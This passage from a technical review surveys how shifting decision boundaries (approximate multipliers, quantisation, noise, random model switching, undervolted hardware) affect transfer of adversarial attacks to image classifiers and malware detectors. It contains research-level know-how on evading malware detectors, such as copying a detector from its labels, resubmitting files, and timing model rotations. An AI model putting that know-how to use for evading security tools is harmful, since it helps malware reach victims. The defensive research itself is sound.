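In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) built a multiplier from these adders and used it in the convolution layers of two trained networks. In 100 million random multiplications of numbers between −1 and 1, the product was too large in absolute value 96% of the time, and larger numbers produced larger errors. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.93% to 97.67% for LeNet-5, a small network for digits, and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

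They then created attacks against the exact networks and tried them on the approximate ones. The table gives the percentage that still worked. For LeNet-5, it also includes results for a milder multiplier, with an average relative error of 12% instead of 33%.

| Attack | LeNet-5 | LeNet-5, milder multiplier | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 12 | 16 | 38 |
| Many gradient steps (PGD) | 28 | 30 | 31 |
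| Most influential pixels (JSMA) | 9 | 42 | 32 |
| Smallest change (C&W) | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Smallest change (DeepFool) | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Local search using scores (LSA) | 18 | 41 | 36 |
| Boundary search using labels (BA) | 17 | 22 | 37 |
| Boundary search using labels (HopSkipJump) | 2 | 4 | 12 |

Most of the attacks failed against the approximate networks, but more succeeded with the milder multiplier in every row. A smaller shift can give no protection. *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the same work, also tested AlexNet with exact multiplication in a shorter, 16-bit number format. The rounding errors were far smaller than the approximate multiplier's, and all three attacks tested transferred 100% of the time.

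Larger errors also reduce the classifier's accuracy. When Guesmi and colleagues approximated every layer, accuracy dropped by 14% for AlexNet and 26% for VGG-11, a deeper network. Keeping the first layer exact recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### The dispute over approximation

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, found cases where an approximate network did worse than the exact one. They tried eight other multipliers in LeNet-5, again with attacks made on the exact network. In the most striking case, they report that an attack that reduces the image's contrast lowered an approximate network's accuracy by 53% and the exact network's by only 0.06%.

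In their full results, the network's accuracy fell from 93% to 45% under the attack, a drop of 48 points rather than 53. The larger figure seems to be measured from the exact network's 98%, so it would include five points lost to the multiplier without any attack. The text also attributes the drop to a different multiplier, with which accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. Accuracy fell by no more than three points under this attack with any of the other seven multipliers.

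The problem isn't limited to one unusual attack, though. Under a many-step gradient attack at ε = 0.05, the same network's accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, while the exact network's fell from 98% to 97%. Under another at ε = 0.2, accuracy fell from 90% to 23% with the worst multiplier and from 98% to 54% for the exact network. Networks with two other multipliers ended that test at 56%, slightly above the exact network. Approximation made little difference for AlexNet.

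Siddique and Hoque also tested transfer between architectures, but these results are hard to trust. Attacks made on LeNet-5 lowered the accuracy of an approximate LeNet-5 from 98% to 97%, while attacks made on AlexNet with equally large changes to the input lowered it to 9%. This conflicts with most other studies, which find that a shared architecture helps an attack transfer. The approximate AlexNet in this test was also only 53% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the attack, compared with about 80% elsewhere in the same paper.

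*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) also reports accuracy on attacked images up to 12% higher or 30% lower than with exact arithmetic, depending on the multiplier, the network and the size of the attack. The worst multiplier used only three of the eight bits in each number, and even without an attack it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 93.5% to 86.2%. The reported gains for LeNet-5 are only 1.5625%, which is exactly one image in 64.

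### Why the effect changes sign

In the two-feature malware detector from the first section, one shift can stop some attacks and help others. The detector's score was 0.6·x₁ − 0.8·x₂ − 1.8, and a program with a score below zero evades it. Suppose retraining rotates the boundary about the point (7, 3), changing the score to 0.8·x₁ − 0.6·x₂ − 3.8. An attacker has used a copy of the old detector to make two modified programs.

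| Modified program | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 7) | −0.8 (evades) | 0.8 (caught) |
| (4, 0) | 0.6 (caught) | −0.6 (evades) |

Both programs are now on the other side of the boundary, so the attacker has lost one evasion and gained another. For a whole set of attack inputs,

new success rate = old success rate − share newly caught + share newly missed

If every input already fools the old model, a shift can only lower the attack's success rate, because there are no other inputs for the new model to miss. This was the case in *Defensive Approximation*, where every attack fooled the exact network 100% of the time. A shift can hardly help, and may do harm, when almost no inputs fool the old model, as with the contrast attack, which left the exact network at 98% accuracy. Part of the dispute therefore comes from differences in how often the attacks fooled the old model before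 the shift.

The boundary shift doesn't explain everything, because a crude enough change also weakens the classifier. The attack at ε = 0.2 had already lowered the exact network's accuracy by 44 points, so a shift could have made the attack more or less effective, but the network with the worst multiplier lost 67 points. That multiplier also caused the most errors on unmodified images, so it had probably moved many of the images the network still classified correctly closer to the boundary.

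An attacker can also make inputs less likely to be newly caught by pushing them further past the boundary. *DNNShield* (2022) compares several approximation defences on attack images made with different levels of confidence. Most of the defences worked fairly well at low and medium confidence, but fixed error rates were not enough to detect the high-confidence images.

### Compressed models

Many small devices run a quantised network, which stores its numbers with fewer bits than the original. Engineers usually quantise a network to save memory and energy rather than to defend it, but doing so also causes a lasting shift in its decision boundary.

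Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, made attacks on 32-bit networks and sent them to 16-bit and 8-bit versions. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Attack made on the 32-bit network | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| DeepFool | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| JSMA | 0.0 | 22.4 | 34.0 |

The 8-bit version resisted DeepFool almost completely but was still vulnerable to JSMA. The largest change to a pixel was about 1% of the brightness scale for DeepFool and 20% for JSMA. Rounding can erase a very small change, and Costa and Pinto find that it can also amplify a larger one. On this evidence, the 8-bit version is protected mostly against attacks that change each pixel only slightly.

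Attacks that make large, visible changes to a small patch of the image are harder to stop this way. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024), one such attack still fooled a 2-bit version of ResNet-34 49.87% of the time. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) also finds that patches made on a 32-bit network transfer to quantised networks with other architectures.

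Quantised networks can also look safer than they are. When Costa and Pinto ran an attack based on random squares directly against the 8-bit network, accuracy stayed at 82.3%. When they ran it on the 32-bit network and transferred the images, accuracy on the 8-bit network fell to 29.9%. Because of rounding, a small change to the input often leaves the output unchanged, so a direct attack gets little information about how to change the image. A surrogate without the rounding still provides that information, so attacks crafted on it can work better than attacks crafted on the victim itself.

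### Copying the changed victim

An attacker who can query the changed victim doesn't have to rely on the old copy. The victim's labels now reflect the new boundary, and they are consistent from one query to the next because that boundary stays put. The attacker can therefore train a new surrogate in the usual way, without repeating any queries.

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, copied and attacked 8-bit networks on small devices. They sent 50,000 images, recorded only the labels, and trained unquantised surrogates. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was about 83%, and attacks made on the surrogates at ε = 8/255 reduced the victim's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. When they copied and attacked the full-precision version in the same way, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 40.2%, so quantisation gave no protection. Collecting the labels took between half an hour and 3.4 hours,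 depending on the device.

Huckelberry and colleagues' attack works about equally well on the quantised and full-precision versions of the victim, which suggests that it doesn't depend on weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, although they argue that it does. Several of the direct attacks they compare it with work much less well on the quantised version. The setting favoured the attacker, who could send the victim's own training images as queries. On a two-class task, detecting whether a picture contains a person, the best attack reduced the quantised version's accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%. Quantisation wasn't the reason for the small drop, because the full-precision version's accuracy fell by about as much, from 86.5% to 74.4%.

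The main evidence on the other side comes from *Defensive Approximation*. When Guesmi and colleagues made a new copy of the approximate LeNet-5, three of the eight attacks never transferred from it, and the other five transferred 13% to 27% of the time. All eight always transferred from a copy of the exact network.

Surprisingly, the many-step gradient attack fooled the approximate network 28% of the time when made on the exact network, but 0% of the time when made on a surrogate trained to imitate the approximate one. The 100% transfer rate for the exact network is also surprising, because some of the attacks stop just past the surrogate's boundary and would need an almost perfect copy to transfer every time. Guesmi and colleagues don't report the number of queries or the fidelity of the copies, so the approximate network may be hard to copy, or the copies may have been poor.

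In *Defending with Errors*, Guesmi and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier's error is always the same for a given input. They believe an attacker could therefore build a smooth model of the approximate network and use its gradients. They suggest randomly varying the errors as a possible remedy, which would make the boundary's shift random instead of fixed.

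## When the victim's boundary moves at every query

If noise disturbs a detector's arithmetic at every query, an attacker can't know exactly where the decision boundary will be when the attack input arrives. But the noise can move the boundary either way, so the detector catches some files it would have missed and misses others it would have caught. Which effect is larger depends mostly on where the attack inputs lie.

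### A one-dimensional model

A simple model ignores every direction except the one at right angles to the boundary. An attack input lies at depth d past the victim's average boundary, or short of it if d is negative. At each query, noise moves the boundary by a random amount that follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The input evades the detector unless the boundary moves past it, so

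chance of evasion = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. It is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.84 at z = 1 and 0.16 at z = −1. Real noise is rarely this tidy, so the percentages below are an illustration, not a prediction.

| | Depth | No noise | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack input past the boundary | 0.5 | 100 | 84 | 69 | 60 |
| Attack input short of the boundary | −0.5 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 40 |
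| Unmodified malware with margin 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| Net transfer rate at depth 0.5 | | 100 | 84 | 67 | 44 |
| Net transfer rate at depth −0.5 | | 0 | 16 | 29 | 24 |

As the noise grows, the values in the first three rows all move towards 50%. Symmetric noise therefore makes attacks that would have transferred less likely to succeed, but makes attacks that would have failed more likely to succeed.

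The last row rises and then falls. At σ = 2, the attack at depth −0.5 evades the detector more often than at σ = 1, but the net rate is lower because the detector also misses much more unmodified malware.

For a set of attack inputs, the effect of noise depends on how their depths are distributed. Suppose 20% of the inputs lie at depth 0.5 and 80% at −0.5, so that the transfer rate without noise is 20%. Noise with σ = 1 raises it to 39%. If the proportions are reversed, the same noise lowers the rate from 80% to 61%. When the transfer rate is low, noise harms the defence only if enough of the failed attacks are near misses. If the 80% that fail in the first example lie at depth −2 instead of −0.5, noise rarely lets them through, and the rate falls from 20% to 16%.

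#### Noise inside the classifier

The same formula applies to some classifiers with many features. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, study a two-class network with normal noise in the inputs to its last layer. The noisy score then follows a normal distribution around the noise-free score, so the score takes the place of the distance. They prove that if an attack can change the noise-free score by at most Δ, it can raise the chance of an error by at most

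Δ / (σ·√(2π))

Doubling the noise halves this limit. But the limit applies to the gap between errors with and without the attack, and that gap also shrinks when the classifier makes more errors on unmodified inputs, as in the last row of the table. The training method that Eustratiadis and colleagues derive from the proof therefore keeps an ordinary classification loss alongside the term that rewards noise.

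Noise in the weights turns the boundary as well as sliding it. In the two-feature malware detector from the first section, independent normal noise with standard deviation s on each weight gives

σ = s·√(x₁² + x₂²)

so the noise is larger for programs with larger feature values. With s = 0.1, the detector misses the original program at (9, 2) 1.5% of the time. The modified program at (6.6, 3.8), which has a depth of 0.88, evades it 88% of the time. If the features only record whether something is present, each feature that an attacker adds to a file also makes the file's score noisier.

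#### When the noise has a direction

Noise can also shift the boundary on average. If it moves the boundary by an average of b in the direction that catches more malware, the chance of evasion becomes Φ((d − b)/σ). With b = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, an attack at depth 0.5 evades 50% of the time instead of 84%, and an attack at depth −0.5 evades 2% of the time instead of 16%. An equal shift in the other direction raises these rates to 98% and 50%. Hardware errors need not average out to zero, and the approximate multiplier of the previous section made most products too large. An average shift works like resetting the detector's threshold, so an operator could get the same effect without noise.

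### Drawing the noise once or every time

For a single submission, it makes no difference on average whether the operator draws the noise once and keeps it or draws new noise at every query. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that a fixed draw is still a random draw, so the chance of a correct answer, as judged before the draw, is the same. This assumes that the attacker didn't adapt the input to that draw.

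Hardware simulations have given similar results. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) studied a chip that stores a network's weights as the electrical conductances of tiny memory cells. Writing the weights introduces lasting errors, and reading them adds fresh noise each time. In a simulation of the chip, they adjusted each source of noise until it reduced clean accuracy by 5%. One-off and recurring noise then led to about the same attack success rate. Noise added to the results of the calculations protected better than noise in the weights. According to Lammie and colleagues, this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input.

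They also sent attack images made on the simulation to the real chip. These succeeded less often than attacks on digital versions of the network, but the attacks on each digital version were made on that same version and didn't have to transfer. The simulated chip gave similar results when attacked directly, so the need to transfer probably doesn't explain all of the real chip's advantage.

### Repeated looks and repeated tries

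Drawing fresh noise matters when the same file goes through the detector more than once. The operator might run each file through the detector 20 times and raise an alarm if any of the 20 looks flags it. The attacker might submit the same file 20 times and need only one success. If p is the chance of evasion on one look, these chances become

20 looks: p²⁰

20 tries: 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

provided that the noise is independent each time. The table uses σ = 0.5 and gives the chance of evasion in percent.

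| Depth | One look, one try | 20 looks | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (unmodified) | 0.003 | 0 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 16 | 0 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 99.9 | 97 | 100 |

Twenty looks almost always stop an attack input that lies half a unit past the boundary, but an attacker who can push the input one unit further gets through 97% of the time. The depth needed grows slowly with the number of looks. An input needs a depth of 1.8σ to get through 20 looks half of the time, and 2.5σ to get through 100.

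Looking 20 times also gives the detector 20 chances to raise a false alarm. At σ = 0.5, a legitimate file one unit from the boundary sets off an alarm 2.3% of the time on one look and 37% of the time over 20. A majority vote would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would also average out the noise and restore the fixed boundary. With a majority vote over 21 looks, the input at depth 0.5 would evade the detector more than 99.9% of the time.

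If the attacker gets 20 tries and the detector checks each one 20 times, with a newly drawn boundary each time, the input at depth 0.5 has a 47% chance of getting through at least once. With more noise, an attacker with enough tries doesn't need a surrogate. At σ = 2, if the detector checks each try only once, unmodified malware with a margin of 2 has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries.

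Lucas and colleagues call this advantage the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels an image by a vote over noisy copies. Their only attack was to resubmit unmodified test images. One version of the classifier drew fresh noise for every prediction, and the other always reused the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the share of images that the first version labelled correctly every time fell below the second version's accuracy, even when each vote covered 100 noisy copies.

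Reusing the same noise weakens a defence against an attacker who knows exactly what that noise is. Lucas and colleagues also attacked a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. When the attack had full access to the defence, accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with noise that was always the same. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. The figures are consistent with their conclusion that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step rather than the randomness, but fresh noise still raised accuracy by 21 points.

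### Attacks on the average boundary

An attacker who knows about the noise can look for an input that works on average. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) explains that an attack computed from one noisy answer points towards the boundary as it was at that moment, but the victim classifies the result with a different boundary. The attack loses some of its effect, just as it does when a surrogate's gradient isn't aligned with the victim's. Averaging gradients over many noisy runs gives a better estimate of the direction towards the average boundary. In the one-dimensional model, this increases d but leaves σ unchanged, because the attacker can't control the noise at the final submission. Däubener and Fischer also conclude that more averaging strengthens an attack but can't cancel the victim's noise.

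Their experiments on images of clothing and on CIFAR-10 support this. Accuracy under attack fell as the attacker averaged over more runs, but averaging by the victim made little difference. Against attacks averaged over 100 runs, one noisy clothing classifier was 35.8% accurate when it used a single run for each prediction and 36.5% when it averaged 100. A possible reason, based on the one-dimensional model, is that less noise makes the outcome more certain for every image, so the victim classifies some images correctly more often and others less often.

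The general method, expectation over transformation, comes from 2018 work by Athalye and colleagues that also broke several published defences based on randomness. An attacker with no access to the victim's internals can still average its answers. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), an attack that repeats each query succeeds almost 80% of the time against noise added to the input and 70% against noise added to the output or internal features. These attacks adjust each image using the victim's scores, so they don't need a surrogate.

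Testing a noisy victim only with transferred attacks can therefore make it look safer than it is. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports an example with models that answer questions about images. A defence that averages over noisy copies of the image appeared to work against a transferred attack, but an attack optimised for that average defeated it.

#### Noise that helped the attacker

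Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give an example of noise making a classifier less robust. Adding noise to the input of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, without further training, lowered its accuracy under a strong attack from 47.0% to 39.0%. Many attack images probably fell just short of the original network's boundary, like those at depth −0.5 in the table, so the noise could push some of them across. The accuracy measure also accumulates successes during the attack, so part of the drop may come from the attacker having many tries against a changing victim.

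Ye and colleagues then trained small extra modules inside the network to cope with the noise, without changing the original weights. Accuracy under attack rose to 70.0%, and to 76.1% with an added image filter, while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%. When they switched off the noise in the version without the filter, accuracy under attack dropped to 37.4%, so the modules worked only in combination with the noise.

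The one-dimensional model doesn't cover this case, because the noise does more than slide the boundary back and forth. After training, the gradients for different noise draws were almost at right angles, so a change that exploits one draw has little effect under another. An attacker then has to average over many draws to find a direction they share. Without the filter, accuracy fell as the attacker averaged over more draws. With the filter, accuracy held up better at the numbers of draws Ye and colleagues tried, but these results don't rule out a stronger attack that averages over more.

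### Small noise in a network's weights

Under the model, noise should often stop attacks that barely cross the boundary but have little effect on those that go well past it. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) tested this quite directly in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. They attacked an ordinary network with full access to it, then added small, normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.01) to its weights and gave it the same attack images. The attacker's model was the victim without its noise, so a poor copy can't explain any failures.

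The attack searches for the smallest change that makes a wrong class's score exceed all the others by a chosen amount, called the confidence. At confidence 0, the image barely crosses the boundary, and higher values push it further past. The original network labelled at most 1.1% of the attacked images correctly. The table gives the noisy network's percentage accuracy on the same images.

| Attack | Images | Confidence 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
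|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | CIFAR-10 | 69.7 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Targeted | Digits | 66.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Targeted | Traffic signs | 41.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Untargeted | CIFAR-10 | 68.6 | 63.9 | 48.1 | 27.4 |
| Untargeted | Digits | 74.2 | 58.1 | 45.6 | 27.9 |
| Untargeted | Traffic signs | 64.2 | 55.7 | 48.2 | 30.5 |

The targeted results fit the prediction well. The noise stopped many of the minimal attacks but hardly any of those at confidence 5. It lowered clean accuracy only from 84.0% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and by no more than 0.1 percentage points on the other two datasets.

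The noisy network would have made some of the remaining errors at confidence 0 without any attack. It mislabelled 30.3% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 16.7% of the unmodified ones, so the attack added only about 14 percentage points. On the digits and traffic signs, the attack caused almost all of the errors.

#### Why minimal attacks failed so often

The noise stopped more of the minimal attacks than the simple model predicts. Under that model, an input exactly on the boundary should evade half the time, and an input slightly past it should do so more often. Only 34% of the targeted digit images still fooled the noisy network, which would correspond to a depth of −0.42σ, short of the boundary.

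Curved boundaries could explain this. An attack that searches for the smallest change tends to end where the wrong class bulges towards the original image, so the correct class surrounds that point on more than one side. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) analyses noise in the input by treating the region of successful attack inputs as a ball. A random step from a point on the surface of a ball lands inside it less than half the time. Weight noise moves the boundary instead of the image, but a similar asymmetry is plausible.

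#### Where the model fits less well

Against the untargeted attacks, the protection the noise gave shrank more slowly as the confidence rose. On the digits, this may be because the changes to the images barely grew, from an average size of 1.19 at confidence 0 to 1.24 at confidence 20. But on CIFAR-10 the average size grew from 0.16 to 1.99, and the noisy network still labelled 27.4% of the images correctly. So a larger change on the original network doesn't always move an image further past the noisy network's boundary.

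The same is true of a different attack, which changes each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8% of the brightness scale. People find many of the resulting images hard to recognise. In the targeted version, the original network classified 15.8% of them correctly and the noisy one 58.6%. The attack takes a limited number of steps and didn't always fool even the original network, so many of its images may have been close to the boundary despite the large changes.

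Zhou and colleagues also tried a vote among 10 to 50 noisy copies of the network. Voting should reduce the noise and help attacks that lie past the average boundary. But a vote among 50 copies correctly classified 58.0% of the targeted digit images at confidence 5, while the single noisy network classified none correctly. A vote can't be correct on an image that every copy misclassifies, so the copies must have differed from the single noisy network in some way, perhaps by having more noise. The results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of voting itself.

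A further experiment with larger noise supports the model. The attacker fooled ten separately trained networks at once, and the victim was a different set of ten with noise in their weights. As the noise increased, accuracy fell on unmodified images and minimal attacks but rose on high-confidence attacks, as expected if noise moved accuracy towards chance in every case.

### Detectors that switch between models

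An operator can also move the boundary by picking a model at random for each query. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts, gave the attacker one of them, and used a randomly chosen network for each prediction. On CIFAR-10 images from a targeted attack at confidence 5, the pool's accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 8.9% for the network with weight noise. Separately trained networks can differ more than slightly altered copies of one network do, while each remains accurate on ordinary images.

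Against this kind of defence, an attack input's chance of success depends on the share of models it fools rather than on its depth. If the operator picks one of ten models at random for each query and the input fools seven of them, the input gets through 70% of the time. The attacker therefore wants an input that fools as many models as possible.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested this approach on four defences that change models in different ways:

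- **DeepMTD** creates networks by disturbing the weights of a base network, and replaces them when the system is idle.
- **Morphence** answers with the most confident of several networks, and replaces them after a set number of queries.
- **MTDeep** uses game theory to decide how often to use each model.
- **StratDef** also chooses a model strategically at each query, from a set selected to include different types.

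These results come from the paper's 2025 revision, which used two collections of Android apps (DREBIN and AndroZoo) and one of Windows programs (SLEIPNIR). The attacker sent each defence about 1,400 to 1,500 files and trained four surrogates of different types on the answers. The attacker then submitted only the modified files that fooled at least three of the four surrogates. The evasion rate is the share of submitted files that got past the defence.

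The highest evasion rate against any defence was 96.3% on DREBIN, 96.1% on AndroZoo and 42.3% on SLEIPNIR. The attack could only add features to the Windows programs in SLEIPNIR, but it could also remove some from the Android apps in DREBIN and AndroZoo. These rates are upper limits for real programs, because the attacks changed lists of features rather than working files. The best defence depended on the dataset. On AndroZoo, the attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time. On SLEIPNIR, it evaded Morphence about 1% of the time, averaged over several attack strategies.

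#### Defences that hardly moved

Rashid and Such then submitted each successful file to the same defence 100 times. Against three of the four defences, every repeat succeeded. Against StratDef, 95% of the repeats succeeded on DREBIN, 53% on SLEIPNIR and 65.4% on AndroZoo.

Two of the defences designed to move the decision boundary gave almost fixed answers in practice. MTDeep never switched models because its calculation always favoured the same one. DeepMTD renewed its networks only when the system was idle. Their high evasion rates therefore reflect these implementations more than the effect of moving the boundary at every query. Rashid and Such recommend testing whether a defence changes its answers after deployment.

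StratDef did vary, but even a 53% repeat rate is not much protection against an attacker with several tries. A file that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in five tries.

For comparison, Rashid and Such tested a fixed defence that flags a file if any of its models does. It works like the repeated looks above, but with different models instead of fresh noise. No transferred attack evaded it on SLEIPNIR, but it raised many more false alarms than most of the other defences, as the model would predict.

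Attacks that skipped the surrogate did better. An attacker who added or removed features at random and checked the defence's answer after each change evaded the defences 72% of the time on DREBIN, 69% on SLEIPNIR and 90.3% on AndroZoo, averaged over all the defences tested, including static ones. Most attacks needed fewer than 150 queries. Switching models doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can keep changing the file until a version evades detection.

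Even a boundary that really moves can do so predictably. Rashid and Such sent one file to their copy of Morphence thousands of times, watched for changes in the answer, and estimated that it replaced its models after about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can copy the detector and submit the attack before the next change, so the boundary stays fixed throughout. Rashid and Such therefore advise against tying model changes to users' queries. They also recommend combining models of different types, since an input that fools one neural network often fools others.

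## The undervolted malware detector

Islam and colleagues designed *Stochastic-HMDs*, the malware detector from the first section, so that random errors in its arithmetic move the decision boundary at every query. In their 2023 conference paper, this noise reduces transfer from 84% to about 6%, but in the 2021 preprint, transfer rises as the noise gets stronger. The results are compatible because they cover different amounts of noise, but it is unclear how much the noise protects against the attack itself.

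### Detectors that monitor the processor

A hardware malware detector classifies a program by how the processor behaves while running it, rather than by the contents of the program's file. The detector has little effect on speed or power use, so it can run all the time. Intel introduced one called Threat Detection Technology, and Microsoft later used it in Defender for Endpoint to detect ransomware.

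Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, in *RHMD* (2017), built such detectors from three kinds of measurement: how often a program executes each type of instruction, how far apart its memory accesses are, and how often certain events occur in the processor. The detectors made a decision roughly once every 10,000 instructions.

Khasawneh and colleagues also found these detectors easy to copy. An attacker who doesn't know which measurements a detector uses or how often it makes a decision can train a copy for each possibility and keep the one that agrees with the detector most. With the right settings, a neural network copied logistic regression detectors with less than 1% error. Adding random instructions to the malware didn't help it evade detection, although random additions did help in McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments. But when the added instructions were chosen using the copy,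 the malware evaded a neural network detector up to 80% of the time with only two additions per short stretch of code.

A retrained neural network could catch the evasive malware, but the attacker could then copy that network and evade it too. After seven rounds, the network could no longer learn to separate malware from legitimate programs.

Khasawneh and colleagues therefore proposed RHMD, a detector that switches randomly between up to six models. The models use different measurements, and some make a decision every 5,000 instructions instead of every 10,000. Evasive malware has to keep getting past whichever model is active for as long as it runs. Copies of RHMD became less accurate as the number of models grew, and malware made with those copies evaded RHMD less often. An attacker who knew all the models could still evade them one after another, but doing so would slow the malware considerably.

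### How low voltage causes random errors

RHMD has to store several models. Islam and colleagues wanted a similar effect from a single model by making the processor itself unreliable.

A processor's logic gates take longer to switch at a lower voltage. If the voltage drops but the clock speed stays the same, some operations don't finish in time and the processor uses a partly wrong result. Multiplication fails first because its circuit is more complex than those for addition or subtraction. Lower voltage also saves power, about 15% at the setting Islam and colleagues recommend.

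They tested this on an Intel laptop processor by lowering the voltage one thousandth of a volt (1 mV) at a time. Multiplications started to go wrong between 103 and 145 mV below the normal voltage, depending on the numbers being multiplied. Additions, subtractions and bitwise operations never went wrong. Even when a product was wrong, its sign and eight lowest bits were always right.

The errors were random. *SecureVolt* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2023), a related paper on image classifiers, gives an example in which multiplying the same two numbers at the same voltage produced three different wrong answers. Some pairs of numbers gave a wrong answer in one run and the right one in another.

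Undervolting was already known as a way to attack computers. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used it to cause errors in programs running in SGX, a protected environment on Intel processors.

### The experiment

The dataset has 3,000 malicious programs and 600 legitimate ones. The malware includes backdoors, trojans, worms, password stealers and fake security software. The legitimate programs include browsers, text editors and system tools. Islam and colleagues recorded which instructions each program executed and used the frequencies of different instruction types as features. They avoided the processor's built-in performance counters, whose values can vary between runs, so any randomness in the results comes from the arithmetic errors.

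The detector is a small neural network with 50 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 units. In the preprint, when its arithmetic is exact, it detects 92.6% of the malware and correctly labels 93.0% of the legitimate programs, for an overall accuracy of 92.7%.

The attack is black-box. The attacker has either the detector's training programs or a separate set, depending on the version of the attack. The attacker trains a surrogate on the detector's labels and uses a variant of the fast gradient sign method to choose which instructions to add. The method can only increase features, because the attacker never removes instructions and adds only ones that don't change what the malware does. Against the exact detector, adding one instruction to each short stretch of code cut the share of malware it caught from about 92% to about 24%.

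Islam and colleagues ran these attacks in simulation rather than on an undervolted processor. They modified a neural network library to introduce random errors into the results of its arithmetic, with the errors spread over the bits roughly as on the real processor.

### Results at a fault rate of 0.1

The 2023 paper compares the exact detector with one with a fault rate of 0.1. The attacker trains a new surrogate for each detector. All figures are percentages.

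| Surrogate | Attacker's training programs | Fidelity, exact | Fidelity, with faults | Transfer, exact | Transfer, with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Same as the detector's | 99 | 86 | 84 | 5.85 |
| Neural network | Separate | 99 | 75.5 | 81.2 | 4.17 |
| Logistic regression | Same as the detector's | 92 | 76 | 72 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92 | 71 | 70.5 | 4.32 |
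| Decision tree | Same as the detector's | 92 | 70 | 33 | 6.15 |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92 | 68 | 31.25 | 5.81 |

The faults made every copy less faithful and reduced transfer by a factor of 5 to 19. Accuracy on unmodified programs fell by only about two percentage points. The detector caught more than 94% of evasive malware for only four of the six surrogates, although Islam and colleagues use that figure to summarise the results. For the logistic regression trained on the detector's own programs, the detection rate was 90.3%.

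Fidelity also predicts transfer poorly for the exact detector. The logistic regression and the decision tree agree with the detector equally often, but attacks made on the logistic regression transfer more than twice as often as those made on the tree. A decision tree has no gradient, so the attack as described can't run on it directly. Islam and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it, and a weaker attack on the tree may account for some of the difference.

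Islam and colleagues also compared their detector with four versions of RHMD, attacking each one through a copy of it. The undervolted detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the strongest version of RHMD missed, and its accuracy on ordinary programs was less than two percentage points lower. It was also slightly faster, taking 7 microseconds per decision compared with 7.8 for an RHMD with four models. One advantage of RHMD is that its randomness comes from ordinary software, whereas the undervolted detector's results depend on a fault rate that they only simulated.

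### How transfer can fall and then rise

In the preprint, Islam and colleagues report that transfer increases with the fault rate. They attribute this to the detector becoming less able to recognise malware of any kind, and consider fault rates above 0.2 impractical.

The simplest way to reconcile this with the 2023 results is to assume that transfer drops sharply when faults are first introduced, reaches a minimum at a low fault rate, and then rises. This is an inference, but it has some support. The preprint reports that the exact detector missed about three quarters of the evasive malware, while low fault rates stopped more than 94% of it.

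The rise probably comes from ordinary misses rather than better attacks. *Enhancing Hardware Malware Detectors' Security through Voltage Over-scaling* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021), a short workshop version, reports that the copies keep getting less faithful as the fault rate rises, so the attacker isn't gaining a better surrogate. But the detector also gets worse at catching malware in general. In the preprint, 14.3% of malware is still undetected after 500 decisions when the arithmetic is exact, compared with 15.6% at a fault rate of 0.1 and 23.8% at 0.5.

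#### The same curve for image classifiers

*SecureVolt* measured transfer at several fault rates and found that it did fall and then rise. Islam and colleagues made attack images on exact networks and tested them on versions of the same networks with simulated faults, so the attacker had a perfect copy except for the faults. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the network mislabelled.

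| Fault rate | Unmodified images | C&W | PGD | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
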